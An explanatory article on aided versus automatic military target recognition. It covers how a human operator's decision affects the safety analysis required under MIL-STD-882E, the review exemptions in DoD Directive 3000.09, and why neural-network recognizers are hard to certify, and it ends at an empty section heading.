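# Aided and automatic target recognition: how a human decision changes what must be proved about the software

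## What is the difference between aided and automatic target recognition?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find and classify military targets in sensor data. The data usually come from a thermal camera, a video camera or an imaging radar, and the targets range from tanks and ships to buried mines and people. The software, or recognizer, can direct an attack by itself, as in a missile that picks out a tank after launch. In aided target recognition (AiTR), it might instead draw a box around a possible tank on a soldier's screen, and the soldier decides what to do next.

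Armed forces often use recognizers in the aided role, partly because the software makes too many mistakes to act alone and partly because the aided role requires less proof. The US military's safety standard requires less analysis and testing of software when a person can intervene before it causes harm, and US weapons policy classifies weapons that engage only operator-selected targets separately, as "semi-autonomous". Whether less proof is enough depends on how many of the software's mistakes the person catches.

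### Who makes the final decision

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) distinguishes AiTR from ATR by who makes the final decision. ATR is fully autonomous, and the usual example is the last phase of a missile's flight, when the seeker finds the target. In AiTR, the software annotates an image, and a human observer makes the final decision about whether the annotations are true and whether they matter.

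Schachter's textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives ATR the same narrow sense, the unaided processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets. But people also use "ATR" for the entire field of military image exploitation, including aided systems. Most ATR systems in this broad sense are aided. Schachter uses "AiTR" to emphasize that a human is in the decision-making loop and that the machine is there to reduce that person's workload.

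The broad sense of "aided" is too loose to settle what must be proved about the software, because a person "in the loop" might confirm every target or do little more than switch the system on. Only the stricter sense, in which a person accepts or rejects each annotation, requires someone to check the recognizer's output for mistakes before a shot is fired.

A machine with aided target recognition can still do other tasks automatically. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes a trial in which forward observers, the soldiers who find targets for artillery, used small drones that searched on their own beyond the observers' line of sight. A squad leader praised the way the drone circled and tracked what it found. The drones flew and searched automatically, but target recognition was still aided.

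### From sensor image to engagement

A thermal image of the edge of a wood might show a tank, a farm truck and a rock still warm from the sun. The recognizer reduces the noise in the image, and then a prescreener marks every region that is roughly target-sized and stands out from its surroundings, which may include all three objects. A classifier then examines each marked region, using stored templates for comparison in older systems and a trained neural network in newer ones. It discards clutter, meaning objects that resemble targets but are not targets, which should include the rock.

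Detection establishes only that something of interest is present, and the later steps make finer distinctions. In Ratches's ground-combat examples, classification separates tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, recognition separates a tank from a truck, and identification separates an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. The meanings of these terms vary between programs. In one that Schachter mentions, a person on foot counted as "identified" once the system had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not lumber or a farm tool.

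Each step needs more detail than the one before. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) cites an old rule of thumb for human viewers from the engineer John Johnson. A person can detect an object if the sensor resolves one pair of light and dark lines across the object's smaller dimension, but needs four pairs to recognize it and eight to identify it. An operator cued to a distant vehicle may therefore have a picture good enough to show that something is there but far too coarse to show whose tank it is.

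The recognizer reports a position, one or more class labels and an estimate of probability for each object. Aided and automatic recognition can be identical up to this point.

In aided mode, the report appears as graphics on a display, such as a box around an object. The operator judges whether the object is a tank and whether it is hostile, then decides whether to attack it. The operator may see a poorer picture than the software did. In an example from Schachter, the recognizer receives 14-bit images at 120 frames a second, while the human watches 8-bit video at 30.

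In automatic mode the same report goes straight to the weapon. In a missile that locks on after launch, according to Ratches and colleagues, the software recognizes the candidate targets, selects one, tracks it, chooses the aim point and guides the missile in. The image may never appear on a screen. A person chose when and roughly where to fire the missile, but did so before the recognizer had produced any output, so nobody could compare the output with the scene.

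The difference is who acts on the report. The same recognizer can work in either mode, though developers would probably tune it differently for each. It scores every candidate and reports those that score above a threshold. A lower threshold finds more real targets and lets through more clutter, a trade-off that makes more sense when an operator will look at each result. But Schachter points out that a recognizer built for an extremely low rate of false alarms would need different algorithms, and that raising the threshold alone would not give the best performance.

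### Cues, misses and base rates

A cue is a mark that shows the operator where a possible target is. A false cue is a cue on something other than a lawful or intended target, and a missed target is a real target that gets no cue. The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects the recognizer examines, and it affects what the operator sees more than most people expect.

Suppose that a recognizer examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are enemy tanks. The base rate is 2 percent. The recognizer cues 90 percent of the tanks and, by mistake, 5 percent of everything else. That makes 18 correct cues, 2 missed targets and 49 false cues. Out of 67 cues, only 27 percent mark a tank. In general, with base rate p, detection rate d and false-cue rate f, the share of cues that are right is

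pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

On a battlefield where 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are enemy tanks, the same software produces 180 correct cues and 40 false ones, so 82 percent of its cues are right.

In automatic mode, a weapon that attacked everything the software cued in the first case would make 49 wrong engagements, meaning attacks on something other than the intended, lawful target. In aided mode, the number depends on the operator. An operator who rejected 44 of the 49 false cues, a catch rate of about 90 percent, would leave five wrong engagements. Checking cues would not help find the two missed tanks, because the software never cued them.

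The term "false cue" also covers more than the false alarms that engineers count in tests. Schachter defines a false alarm as a detection that matches no target in the test's database of true positions. Such a test could count a NATO army's T-72 as a correct detection, though the cue would be false on the battlefield. Ratches similarly notes that detecting a person may once have been enough, but soldiers now also have to determine whether that person means them harm.

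*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely inside the Pentagon's AI office, defines assurance as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will do what it should, within a defined scope, without unacceptable risk. Those grounds consist of evidence and argument. For the recognizer in the example, assurance in automatic mode would require showing that its rate of false cues is tolerable with nobody checking, and that the 5 percent will hold in places where nobody tested it. In aided mode, the argument can rely on how often the operator catches errors, but that rate also needs evidence.

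Such evidence is hard to gather when errors are rare. Schachter calculates that to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometer, testers would have to establish what is actually in an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which is not feasible.

### Early recognizers and their human rivals

The preference for aided use is older than machine learning. Ratches and colleagues reviewed ten years of work in US Army laboratories, most of it on the aided mode, and drew on tests of more than 75 recognizers since the early 1980s. Many of the tests took place at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on a 400-to-1 scale model landscape, with targets, rocks and trees painted by hand to look like real ones seen through a thermal camera. Because the scenes were repeatable, the Army could compare recognizers built years apart.

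Engineers wrote the early target recognition algorithms from intuition. The software marked a region that contrasted with its background, traced its outline and measured features such as the perimeter or the ratio of height to length. A statistical rule then used those measurements to classify the object. Even in low clutter, these systems detected no more than 70 percent of targets, and their recognition was little better than guessing. Template matching, which arrived in the late 1980s, raised detection to about 80 percent in low to medium clutter but still produced many false alarms.

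The most telling test gave the same images, with fairly little clutter, to recognizers and to people. The mean results were these:

| Measure | Recognizers | Human observers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| False alarms per square degree of view | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Correct label, three vehicle types | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Correct label, eight vehicle types | 0.29 | 0.59 |

The software found as many targets as the people did but raised 35 times as many false alarms. That is close to ideal for aided use, because the software is fast and does not tire, and people are much better at rejecting false alarms. The people also confused different pairs of vehicles than the recognizers did, which is encouraging because a checker who makes the same mistakes as the software can't catch them. But the people examined the images without seeing the software's output, so the test could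 not show how they would have judged an object that already had a box and a label on it.

Ratches and colleagues called acceptable autonomous operation "still an unattainable goal". Fourteen years later, Ratches was only a little more hopeful, writing that a human with a recognizer could acquire targets about ten times as fast as a human alone, and that aided recognition would mature sooner than automatic recognition. But in ground combat, Ratches wrote, false alarms could be so frequent that operators would turn the system off.

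### Why learned recognizers are harder to certify

Neural networks, which the 1997 review mentions only as under evaluation, have since replaced hand-chosen features in much of the research. Their scores look far better. They correctly classify about 99 percent of the vehicles in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that has been the standard benchmark for over 25 years.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested what explains that number by blanking out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and training a modern network on the thin border that remained. The network still named the right vehicle 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance, so the ground around each vehicle was often enough to identify it.

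This shortcut fails when the ground changes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), a larger benchmark with 40 types of civilian vehicle, includes a setting in which the test scenes differ from the training scenes. Shaya trained the network on two simple scenes, where it reached 97 percent accuracy on images held back from training. Accuracy fell to 23 percent in factory, urban and woodland scenes that were new to it. Hiding the background raised this to 31 percent, so the background caused some of the loss, but most of it had other causes. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a truck, and a military developer would train on more than two scenes. The drop therefore doesn't predict how much accuracy a fielded system would lose, but it shows that a high test score may not carry over to new scenes.

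Gaps in the training data cause errors that are harder to notice. In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on forty vehicle types but left out images of ten of them at the radar's viewing angle. At the largest gap in angle, the network labeled almost 90 percent of the images of those ten types as one of the other thirty. The network had to choose one of the forty types, and random guesses would have fallen among the thirty 75 percent of the time, but an operator would see only a familiar label. Since the viewing angle is always known, Shaya suggests sending an image to an analyst whenever the nearest training angle is too far away. A recognizer that followed this rule would be automatic for some images and aided for others.

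Using camera imagery does not easily remove the need for military data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage, using only the categories "person" and "vehicle". The best detector reached an average precision of 29 percent, a score that reflects both finding objects and avoiding false detections. Some failures were technicalities, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. None of the detectors had been trained on military imagery.

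None of these weaknesses is visible in the code. With hand-written rules, a reviewer can read that the software marks a region above a certain contrast and compares its height with its length, and can trace a bad result to the step that produced it. Readable rules did not guarantee good recognition. The early Army systems had them but performed poorly, and they also got worse on unfamiliar targets. The code of a neural network mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers. How the network tells a tank from a tractor depends on the values of millions of those numbers, which training has set from examples.

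The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that an ordinary component has a written specification, whereas a learned component has a set of training examples. Testers must find out whether the learned component has picked up a spurious correlation, such as the one in the radar images. The report cites a leading image classifier with 97 percent accuracy, while a common requirement for safety-critical systems is one error in a billion. It says existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone. Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output, and that typically no formal theory guarantees how a network will behave.

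That creates a problem for developers of learned recognizers when a safety process calls for code review. In *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*, a briefing from two US Navy institutions, Miller and Nagy consider such review of learned functions "not practicable" and say the way to avoid it is to reduce the function's autonomy.

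## How does a human decision reduce the safety work that the standard requires?

The advice to reduce autonomy makes sense because the US military classifies software by how much control it has over a hazard. The rules are in the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E. It covers all kinds of hazards, including explosives and toxic materials, and a few of its pages set out how much analysis and testing a recognizer needs.

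Those pages date from 2012, and no later edition seems to have replaced the standard. A Pentagon briefing by DeLuca and Vega (2024), *MIL-STD-882E*, describes a September 2023 amendment on civilian harm. A working group had also found 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, was still only a possibility. A safety supplement that the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued on May 1, 2026 still refers to 882E.

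### From severity to level of rigor

The process starts from a possible mishap, which the standard defines as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. This presumably includes killing a farmer because the recognizer labeled a truck as a tank, since the operator meant to hit something else, but it excludes killing an enemy soldier on purpose.

Engineers rate how bad the mishap could be on a four-step scale. "Catastrophic" includes any death, any permanent total disability and any loss of $10 million or more. "Critical" includes permanent partial disability and injuries that put three or more people in the hospital, while "marginal" and "negligible" cover lesser harm. A recognizer that helps to aim a weapon will almost always be rated catastrophic. Adding an operator doesn't lower the rating, because guidance from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities, *Software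 System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), uses the "unmitigated" severity, meaning the harm that would follow if nothing stopped the failure.

Engineers next assess how much control the software has. They do not estimate how likely the failure is, as they would for hardware, because the standard states that the probability of a software failure is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data. They assign each software function to one of five control categories and look up the category and the severity in a matrix, which gives a criticality index from 1 to 5. The index sets the level of rigor, which is the minimum analysis and testing that the program must carry out.

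For a catastrophic mishap, the matrix gives these results:

| Control category | What the software does | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no possibility of detecting a failure and intervening safely | 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately to control a mishap | 1 | Same as category 1 |
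| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another control must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions; either way, redundant and independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| 4. Influential | Generates safety-related information for an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap requires no operator action | 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
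| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety-significant information | 5 | None |

Index 4, which requires only safety testing, applies to less severe mishaps.

Categories 1 and 2 have the same index. A designer who adds a stop button to an automatic weapon might move its software from category 1 to category 2, but the program would still have to do all the same work. The relief starts at category 3, where analysis of the code drops out. (If the worst possible mishap were only critical, the move from category 1 to category 2 would already lower the index from 1 to 2.)

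The matrix does not account for the accuracy of the recognizer or the operator. A recognizer that cues 5 percent of farm trucks by mistake gets the same category as one that cues 50 percent, provided that both have the same role in the same weapon. The matrix also does not distinguish an operator who catches nine false cues in ten from one who catches none. This is deliberate. The matrix, which the standard describes as "not an assessment of risk", determines how much effort a program should spend on the software. Engineers assess the risk afterward, using what they learned from that work.

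The Joint Services guidance shows what one step on the index is worth. Its long list of tasks includes five that apply only at index 1:

- a detailed walkthrough of the safety-critical code
- an inspection of the code for faults
- an analysis of every path through the safety functions
- a check that every variable and statement in critical modules has a predefined behavior
- a demanding form of structural test, called modified condition/decision coverage

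Most of the list still applies at index 2. Moving there from index 1 removes the close reading of code but leaves most of the testing in place. Engineers must still feed the software abnormal inputs, review the user interface and check simulations against real hardware. They must also review the code for compliance with coding standards, which the guidance requires at every level. A program can adjust the list if the buyer agrees.

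A program can leave even index 1 tasks undone, but it must then record the software's contribution to risk as "high". The program manager either pays for the missing work or asks the responsible authority to accept the risk. Unfinished work counts as a "serious" risk at index 2 and a "medium" one at index 3. Moving from index 1 to index 2 or 3 therefore shortens the list of tasks and lowers the risk level recorded for any left undone.

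### Why Navy engineers want learned software in category 3

Three Navy engineers, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, applied these rules to machine learning in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). They start from the code analysis that index 1 requires and conclude that the required work is likely impossible to complete for a learned function.

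The analysis is meant to expose programming errors. Suppose an old-fashioned recognizer accepts an object as a tank if its contrast is above a threshold and its ratio of height to length is below a limit. Modified condition/decision coverage requires test cases showing that each condition can change the result by itself. These tests and the accompanying review have a good chance of exposing a wrong comparison or a missing condition.

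A neural network has few conditions of this kind, and a single picture of a tank may run nearly all of its code. Since its behavior depends on its trained values, neither the tests nor the review would show whether it will mistake a tractor for a tank. Testing every possible input would show this, but Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards point out that the computing time makes such testing almost impossible even for small systems.

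They propose making the learned function matter less to safety. A designer could do that by lowering the severity of the worst mishap, but this is hard with a weapon, since a smaller warhead can still kill. The alternative is to give the software less control. Where a catastrophic mishap is possible and the software either controls the hardware or supplies safety-critical information, they regard category 3 as the safest category available, and therefore the one to aim for.

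The recommendations were developed using a fictional system, much like a pair of guided missiles, in which two robots deliver hazardous packages to one person. Each robot navigates by satellite until it is near its destination. A neural network then picks out the recipient from other people and guides the robot to that person. Both packages must arrive at the same moment, and delivery to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap.

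Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards recommend asking whether such a function needs machine learning, because engineers know how to analyze conventional code. If the function does need it, the developer should justify the function's autonomy in writing and document how the design "can or cannot include a human in the loop" or conventional technology that provides a check. Where no check is possible, the developer should state the method's weaknesses, its expected success rate, where the training data came from, and whether outsiders will review the data. A human decision and an ordinary mechanical or electronic interlock are thus two ways to reduce autonomy.

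The argument is convincing about code review, since there is little point in requiring people to read code that cannot answer the question. Moving to category 3 removes the tasks that are most clearly futile for a neural network, but some of the remaining work isn't very informative either. Index 2 still requires analysis of the architecture and design, and the engineers list as an unresolved problem what such analysis would mean when even the developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. The remaining structural tests are also weak evidence. One requires test cases that run every statement in the code, which a network may nearly achieve with one image.

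Reaching category 3 also takes more than adding a person. The engineers note that the learned system may be the only part of a weapon that examines the data and makes decisions from it, which leaves nothing to check those decisions against.

### One recognizer in three designs

As an example, suppose an armored vehicle has a thermal camera, a recognizer and a missile launcher. The mishap to prevent is a missile strike on a civilian or friendly vehicle. The recognizer stays the same while the design around it changes.

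In the automatic design, the launcher fires at anything the recognizer labels as an enemy tank. The software is in category 1 and has an index of 1, so the program must analyze the code. If the crew had ten seconds to cancel each launch, the software might qualify for category 2, but the index would not change.

In the single-image design, the recognizer draws a box on the thermal image, and a gunner uses that image to decide whether to fire. Almost anyone would say this design has a human in the loop, and it resembles the part of category 3 that covers software whose commands a person must complete. But category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each hazard and redundant sources of safety-significant information, and the gunner has only one image. If the camera's resolution is too low to distinguish a tractor from a tank at the target's distance, the software and the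 gunner can both misidentify the vehicle.

The nearest alternative is category 2, which includes displays that require an operator to act immediately. A gunner who has three seconds to respond to a cue seems to belong there. But the category describes a predetermined action that controls a mishap, such as shutting a valve when a warning light comes on, whereas the gunner's action could cause the mishap. A gunner who has plenty of time but only one image doesn't fit either definition well. A cautious safety engineer would choose category 2, and the human decision would then remove none of the required work.

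Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, a conference presentation of personal views, reaches a similar result by arithmetic. A fault tree sets out which failures must happen together to produce a mishap. Smith assumes that the software always fails, that an operator errs once in 1,000 times and that a hardware safeguard fails once in 10,000. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

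- software and one operator: 1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻³
- software and two hardware safeguards: 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸
- software and three hardware safeguards: 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

As a rule of thumb, Smith places results from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁸ in category 2 and results from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² in category 3. A display backed by one operator therefore falls in category 2. The boundary is rough, since one of Smith's category 2 examples has two safeguards and a result of exactly 10⁻⁸.

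The operator's error rate is the least certain number in the calculation. One error in 1,000 is a nominal value, and it may be far too low for a person judging a blurry vehicle. A gunner who catches 90 percent of false cues misses one in ten, so the first calculation becomes 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Smith's scale does not specify whether a result that high belongs in category 1 or category 2. A gunner who catches most of the recognizer's mistakes might therefore still not lower the result enough to place the weapon in a different category from an automatic one. The true figure is higher if the same objects tend to fool both the gunner and the software.

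In the second-source design, the gunner also has live video from a drone and a map of friendly vehicles, which report their positions by radio. These sources help only if they are independent, meaning that whatever makes the software fail does not also make them fail. A second computer running the same network would protect against a broken processor but would repeat any confusion between tractors and tanks. A gunner judges the picture differently from the software, which has some value, as the Army's old comparisons of people and recognizers suggested. But if there is only one camera, fog on its lens affects both the gunner and the software.

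NATO's *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016) describes an accident in which an attack relied on a single source for the target's position. A coalition company was using a satellite positioning device to mark an enemy convoy for an attack aircraft. The device, which had been intended as a search-and-rescue beacon, briefly lost power and transmitted its own position when it came back on. The aircraft loaded those coordinates into a precision-guided weapon, which struck the company. A separate report of the convoy's position would not have matched the coordinates, and the mismatch would have given someone a reason to stop the attack.

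Even the second-source design does not automatically reach category 3, because the safeguards must cover each hazard. The map could show that the recognizer has cued an allied tank, but it can't help with a farm truck, which doesn't report its position. The drone video could expose both errors if it is sharp enough, but the farmer may still have only one independent safeguard, while the allied crew has two. The standard calls for "several" safeguards when software supplies critical information, which Smith takes to mean at least three.

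The video and the map are also hard to count as separate safeguards because both work only through the gunner, and a gunner who fires without looking at either bypasses both. An interlock that blocks any launch toward a friendly vehicle's reported position would work regardless of where the gunner was looking. With enough safeguards that don't rely on the gunner, the recognizer could plausibly move into category 3, and the program could skip the code-level analysis. The gunner's decision is part of the case for that reduction, but the reduction depends on the independent safeguards.

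### Could a cue be merely "influential"?

A developer might aim for category 4 instead, which would lower the index to 3 and also remove the analysis of the design. Category 4 covers information that an operator uses to make decisions when avoiding a mishap requires no operator action. Taken alone, this definition fits the single-image design quite well. A false cue on a tractor harms nobody until someone fires, so no mishap occurs if the gunner does nothing, even if the gunner has fallen asleep.

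But the definition also limits category 4 to "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal or negligible harm. The standard uses "safety-critical" where someone could die, and it lists safety-critical information used for critical decisions under category 3. Smith reads the definition the same way and adds that "influential" implies no mishap if the software fails. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards also treat category 3 as the limit for safety-critical information. The developer has a good reply: the matrix contains an entry for category 4 with catastrophic severity, which would seem to have no purpose if the definition rules out that combination.

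Not firing also avoids only some hazards. If the recognizer is looking for incoming missiles, a missed target or an ignored cue could kill the crew. The operator then has to act immediately, as category 2 describes. The same recognizer could therefore have a safe default when it helps to attack tanks but not when it helps to defend a ship.

Even in an attack, the cue is meant to help the gunner fire sooner. Ignoring every cue would avoid the wrong engagements that cues cause, but it would also defeat their purpose. A gunner who acts on cues can prevent a wrong engagement only by noticing which cue is wrong. The standard's category definitions fit a machine that will do harm unless a person stops it. In aided recognition, the person who is supposed to prevent the harm also carries it out, so the single-image design fits none of the categories neatly. For a lethal weapon, though, the definitions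 favor the stricter reading, and "influential" looks like the wrong label.

The label is more plausible for a recognizer that adds marks to an intelligence map, which analysts consult over several days. The danger is that people will find new uses for the map. NATO describes information systems built to give commanders a general picture of the battlefield. Soldiers began to direct artillery with them, and suppliers then connected them to fire-control systems, after which an error could send shells to the wrong place. The US standard advises engineers to reassess the control categories when older software becomes part of a larger system.

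NATO's scheme makes it harder to argue that a human decision reduces the required safety work. It has four control categories and no "influential" one, so a cue that provides safety-related information cannot rank below the category that requires several independent safeguards. It also recommends some review of safety-critical code at indexes 2 and 3, where the US matrix does not call for code analysis.

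### The operator as a safety measure

The standard gives the operator's check much less weight in its ranking of ways to reduce risk than in its table of control categories. The ranking is by effectiveness. Eliminating the hazard comes first, followed by changing the design, adding engineered safety features and installing warning devices. Procedures, training, signs and protective equipment come last. For catastrophic and critical hazards, programs should avoid relying on that last group alone.

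A rule that the gunner must confirm every target is a procedure, and the skill to follow it comes from training. The trigger is an engineered feature, since the missile physically cannot launch until someone presses it. It protects strongly against unintended launches, but not against a gunner who presses it after mistaking a tractor for a tank. The single-image design relies only on the gunner's judgment to prevent that mistake, and judgment belongs to the group of measures that the standard ranks as least effective.

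The standard also requires programs to validate the effectiveness of every safety measure they select, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. If the gunner's check is one of those measures, the program needs evidence that it works. But the mandatory sections, which specify what a program must examine in index 1 software, set no level of rigor for operators, even when a gunner's judgment is the only safeguard against firing a missile on a false cue. NATO's guidance already warns, though without data, that each generation of users trusts computers more and is less likely to double-check them before acting.

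The label "influential" would widen this gap. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' list requires a review of the user interface at indices 1 and 2 but not at index 3. A developer who persuaded the safety reviewers that a cue was merely influential would no longer have to do that review, even though the gunner would be using that interface to catch the recognizer's mistakes.

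## How does weapons policy treat a system whose operator selects the target?

US weapons policy gives a gunner's decision far more weight than the safety standard does. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the original 2012 version and classifies weapons by who selects the target. If a gunner selects it, the weapon is exempt from two reviews by senior Pentagon officials, even if the gunner has only a single thermal image to go on.

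### Three kinds of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous one whose operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

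A semi-autonomous weapon can use software to find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target in the final approach. It remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. A weapon with aided target recognition therefore normally belongs in this class.

Some weapons with automatic recognition also count as semi-autonomous, because the operator may select a group of targets instead of a single one. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a type of tank does not. Suppose a crew knows that a column of T-72s is behind a ridge and fires a missile that can find a T-72 by itself. The crew has selected the column, so the missile is semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the column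 will be in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. If the crew fires the same missile into a valley where T-72s might turn up, it has selected only a type of target, and the missile is acting as an autonomous weapon.

In both cases the seeker picks out a tank and nobody checks its choice. If a farm truck has joined the column, only the recognizer can prevent a wrong engagement. The policy's distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is therefore different from the distinction between aided and automatic recognition, and a weapon can be labeled semi-autonomous even if no person will see the recognizer's output. For the missile, the label depends on procedures, which the safety standard ranks among the least effective ways to reduce risk.

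Even when a person sees the output, the definitions do not specify how long the operator must look, what the operator must be able to see or how many false cues the operator must catch. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and one could argue that a gunner who approves every box within a second has left the identifying to the software. But the directive explicitly lists cueing as a semi-autonomous function, so a developer could reply that the gunner still controls the decision, and the directive's wording would probably support the developer.

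### What the senior reviews involve

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

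The first review covers design and plans. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and that its design and planned use account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. They also check that the planned tests are demanding enough, given the harm an unintended engagement could cause.

At the second review, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. They must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could cause failures. This monitoring is especially relevant to learned recognizers, whose accuracy can fall sharply in new scenes.

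Semi-autonomous weapons skip both reviews. So do three kinds of autonomous weapon, all restricted to attacking objects and not people:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming

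For a crewed armored vehicle with a recognizer and missiles, the rules give these results:

| How the weapon works | Class | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The recognizer cues possible tanks, and a gunner selects each target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The crew selects a known column of tanks, and the missile picks one after launch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The crew selects an area, and the missile attacks any T-72 it finds | Autonomous | Yes |
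| The launcher attacks anything labeled as an enemy tank unless the crew cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The launcher shoots down incoming missiles unless the crew cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

Weapons policy therefore gives much less weight to an operator's power to cancel than to the power to select the target, except in defense. The safety standard treats a stop button in much the same way.

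A semi-autonomous weapon keeps its exemption only if it has no mode intended for autonomous operation. If the vehicle had a switch that let the recognizer fire without the gunner, the program would need both reviews, even if crews expected to leave the switch off. Adding such a mode later would also bring the weapon under review. Commanders may not use a weapon outside the exempt categories without specific approval. These rules matter because a small change to the software around the recognizer might be enough to switch from one mode to the other.

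The Department of Defense mostly relies on the armed services to apply these distinctions to their own weapons. The services submit the weapons that need approval, and acquisition guidance is supposed to require programs to document why a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. A working group of Pentagon offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only if a service or agency asks. The directive does not itself require anyone outside the service to confirm that the operator will actually choose the targets.

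It is also hard to tell how often the reviews happen. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed one. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials later repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been or would be under review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that senior officials have still not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

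At the time of the 2019 statement, developers may have had no autonomous weapons ready for review, or they may have kept an operator in their designs partly to avoid one. Either way, for at least seven years the exemptions covered every weapon that the Pentagon fielded under the directive. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver and, through 2029, to send the defense committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

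### What a semi-autonomous program must still do

A program that skips the reviews must still meet most of the directive's requirements, which apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike. A program that puts an aided recognizer on a weapon must verify and validate its hardware and software, and it must test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also get a legal review and follow MIL-STD-882E on system safety. Changes made after the first operational tests require further testing. The relevant personnel must be able to understand, audit and explain the data and technology, which is difficult for a neural network with millions of trained values.

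Other requirements concern the operator. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand. It must make clear what they need to do and what the system will do, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The service must certify that it has trained operators in what the weapon can do and in exercising judgment over the use of force, and must establish training that covers the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions.

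On paper, the semi-autonomous label removes very little of the evidence that a program should have. It mainly removes the need to convince three senior officials, twice, that the evidence is good enough. Under the safety standard, by contrast, a lower index removes particular tasks. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the directive sets no numbers. It requires "sufficient confidence" and a reduction of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and a program manager with a tight schedule might accept less evidence of these than the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would.

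The requirements for the operator are also weaker than they look. The interface rules, meant to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", deal with instructions, system status and controls, so an interface could satisfy all of them while showing the gunner a thermal image too coarse to distinguish a tractor from a tank. Realistic testing ought to show how often gunners accept false cues, but the directive does not specifically require a program to measure this.

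*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition, and officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines. This evidence is relevant to aided systems because Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's AI principles binding on weapons, but it does not show that aided systems follow those principles any less closely than autonomous ones. An exempt program does, however, have fewer senior people who might notice a lapse.

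### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

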